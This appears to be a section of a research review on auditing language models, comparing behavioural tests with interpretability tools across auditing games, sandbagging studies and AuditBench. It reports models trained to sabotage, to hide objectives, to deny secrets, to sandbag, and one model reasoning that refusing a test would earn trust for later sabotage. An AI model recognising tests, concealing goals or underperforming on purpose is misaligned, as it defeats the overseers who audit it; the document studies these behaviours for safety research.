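A harder problem arises if a model can recognise a test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work. In one test, a supposed employee ordered one of these models to release another AI system without permission. The model's written reasoning included the possibilities that the order was a test and that refusing would earn trust useful for later sabotage. The model refused, and anyone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

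That model's written reasoning showed that it recognised tests. If a model recognised tests without writing anything about them, the difference between testing and use would itself be a distribution shift. Every test the model recognised would measure its behaviour under testing rather than in use, so adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

Developers have started to look for this kind of recognition in models' activations and to report the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, Anthropic reported internal signs that the model treated some scenarios as artificial. When researchers suppressed those signs, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. For the Claude Mythos 5 card, from June 2026, the company also used interpretability tools to look for mental states that the model doesn't put into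 words. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the cards usually hedge such findings because nobody has an independent way to check them. Most of the case studies also don't compare the findings with what a careful reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so it's hard to tell how much the tools added.

The suppression experiment is better evidence than reading activations because it suppresses a direction and measures the behaviour that follows. It still can't establish how the model behaves in real use, since the suppression may have other effects.

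### Games with a hidden fault

Auditing games compare methods directly. One team trains a model with a fault, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. Three of four teams found the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

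People often cite this result to argue for access to a model's internals. But the winning teams also had the training data, and four teams are too few to separate the effects of the two. A language model can play the same game many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an automated investigator found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and combining the findings of many parallel investigators raised the figure to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to its success. The percentages may be too high, because the developers had used this same game while improving the agent.

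Internal tools have done less well in later games. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One secret was the user's gender, and another was an instruction in code. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret. Sparse autoencoders usually improved its guesses, but a simple behavioural method worked better. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, with words such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. The guesses were then right more than 90 per cent of the time for these two kinds of secret. Internal tools did worse partly because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret at that moment, so the activations may contain no trace of it.

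In an earlier draft of the same work, the internal tools looked much better at finding a third kind of secret, a hidden word. Those models were trained on little except conversations about the secret, which left unusually strong traces in their activations. When Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the advantage disappeared. As with the trojans in image classifiers, a fault planted by narrow training may be easier to find from a model's internals than a natural one. Training the models not to confess, by contrast, makes the fault harder to find through conversation.

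AuditBench deals with part of this problem by varying the training. It contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with 14 different faults, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned their fault from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could always chat with the model and received one extra tool at a time. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

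| Extra tool | Access | Faults found (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat only | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, with automatic prompts | Behaviour | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatic prompts | Behaviour | 53.2 |
| Starting the model's reply, with automatic prompts | Behaviour | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without automatic prompts | Behaviour | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Steering towards honesty | Internals | 22.3 |

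Internal tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The best behavioural tools also helped much less on the hardest group, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

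The results in the table depend heavily on how the tools were set up for the agent. The three behavioural tools were useless until a second language model wrote varied prompts for them. Without that help, the agent didn't use text completion at all in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Internal tools also failed for reasons unrelated to the information they provided. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have made more of the same evidence. The tools also weren't compared at quite equal effort, since the limit on the agent's own writing didn't count the second language model's work.

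### Hidden and open misbehaviour

Behavioural testing works well when a model does not try to avoid detection. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, a researcher used Petri on the three saboteurs and two harmless models, and sorted all five correctly within two hours. Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. To identify the other two, the researcher had to read the most suspicious of the roughly 2,100 transcripts from each audit.

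Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report a much harder game at the UK's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. One team produced two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers. The other team first had 160 hours to tell the models apart without training them. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

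Reading transcripts and varying the prompts had failed to detect sandbagging. Linear probes for deception did better, and correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tasks. But they also raised false alarms on some models that the first team had given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The team using the probes didn't know when to trust them, so the probes did little to improve its verdicts.

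The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question, which is neither a probe nor an ordinary test. This restored every sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so it removed sandbagging more reliably than it detected it. Even with this method and another 80 hours, the team classified only two of the five correctly. Sandbagging that researchers planted may also be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model develops on its own.

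### Predicting the effect of an edit

The CHIVE data test forecasts of behaviour on new inputs more directly than planted faults do, because each prompt edit is a small stress test with a measured result. Karvonen and colleagues used language models as predictors, giving them a transcript and a proposed edit and asking for the probability that the edit would substantially change a particular behaviour. Some of these predictors could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads the original model's activations. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a language model that answers questions about activations) and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.

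This comparison meets most of the conditions for fairness. Every predictor was tested on the same 1,294 claims about Gemma, and the outcomes were determined by running the edits. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. The behavioural baseline was a strong language model that could read the whole transcript. The table gives AUC-ROC.

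| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. More requests to the tools, more positions in the text and overnight automatic tuning didn't change the result for Opus.

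The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause in only 3 of 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour. Its descriptions were sometimes misleading. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, although the user hadn't named a streamer. It filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor that read them wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The predictor that saw only the transcript noticed where "xqc" came from.

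Even if the tools are meant to suggest causes rather than choose between them, language models can sometimes suggest the right cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases where the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time.

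In this contest, the predictors couldn't ablate or patch anything, because changing the activations comes close to running the experiment whose result they had to forecast. This excluded the methods that gave the best causal evidence elsewhere, including the interventions Huang and colleagues used to locate causal variables. A clean change of prompt could also explain the behaviours, which favours a predictor that reads the prompt. So the result is evidence against forecasting ordinary behaviour by reading activations, but the contest didn't test forecasts based on circuits.

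### Three views of what interpretability is for

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretation can be a form of evaluation, and they set a standard for each use. A claim must be falsifiable to guide repairs, reproducible to expose faulty reasoning behind right answers, and predictive to anticipate failures. They illustrate the second use with a translation model that makes "the doctor" masculine in Spanish. A neuron that is active in these cases might respond to doctors or to men. If every doctor in the data is male, only unfamiliar sentences can show which, and the neuron would indicate bias only if it responds to doctors.

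They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. They rate sparse autoencoders as possibly predictive, but the CHIVE results make that less likely. They rate probes as reproducible, which seems generous, since the probes in the sandbagging game gave wrong results on double negatives. Their argument describes what a successful method would have to do, and the closest existing example is probably the set of proofs by Gross and colleagues. Those proofs do bound a network's accuracy, but only for tiny networks with an exactly defined task.

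Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes its interpretability team's move away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems where researchers can measure progress on test tasks. The team recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and developing something more complex only when those fail. Much of the evidence supports this order. A linear probe beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests after a distribution shift, and the first words of a reply exposed secrets better than a dictionary of features did. The approach still uses internals, since probes read activations. Its main weakness is that the test tasks need known answers. A method can do well on them and still fail to detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so, because researchers have no known answer to check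 against.

In the contests of 2025 and 2026, behavioural tests were mostly enough for faults that show up in conversation, and CHIVE found no benefit from three different internal tools. But the behavioural tests missed the sandbagging models, while a probe detected one of them. An external test of the COVID classifiers can't expose a shortcut that stays reliable at the second hospital. In the hidden-objective game, the one team that lost could only talk to the model. None of these cases shows that internal analysis is reliable, but anyone claiming that behavioural tests are enough would need one that succeeds in them.
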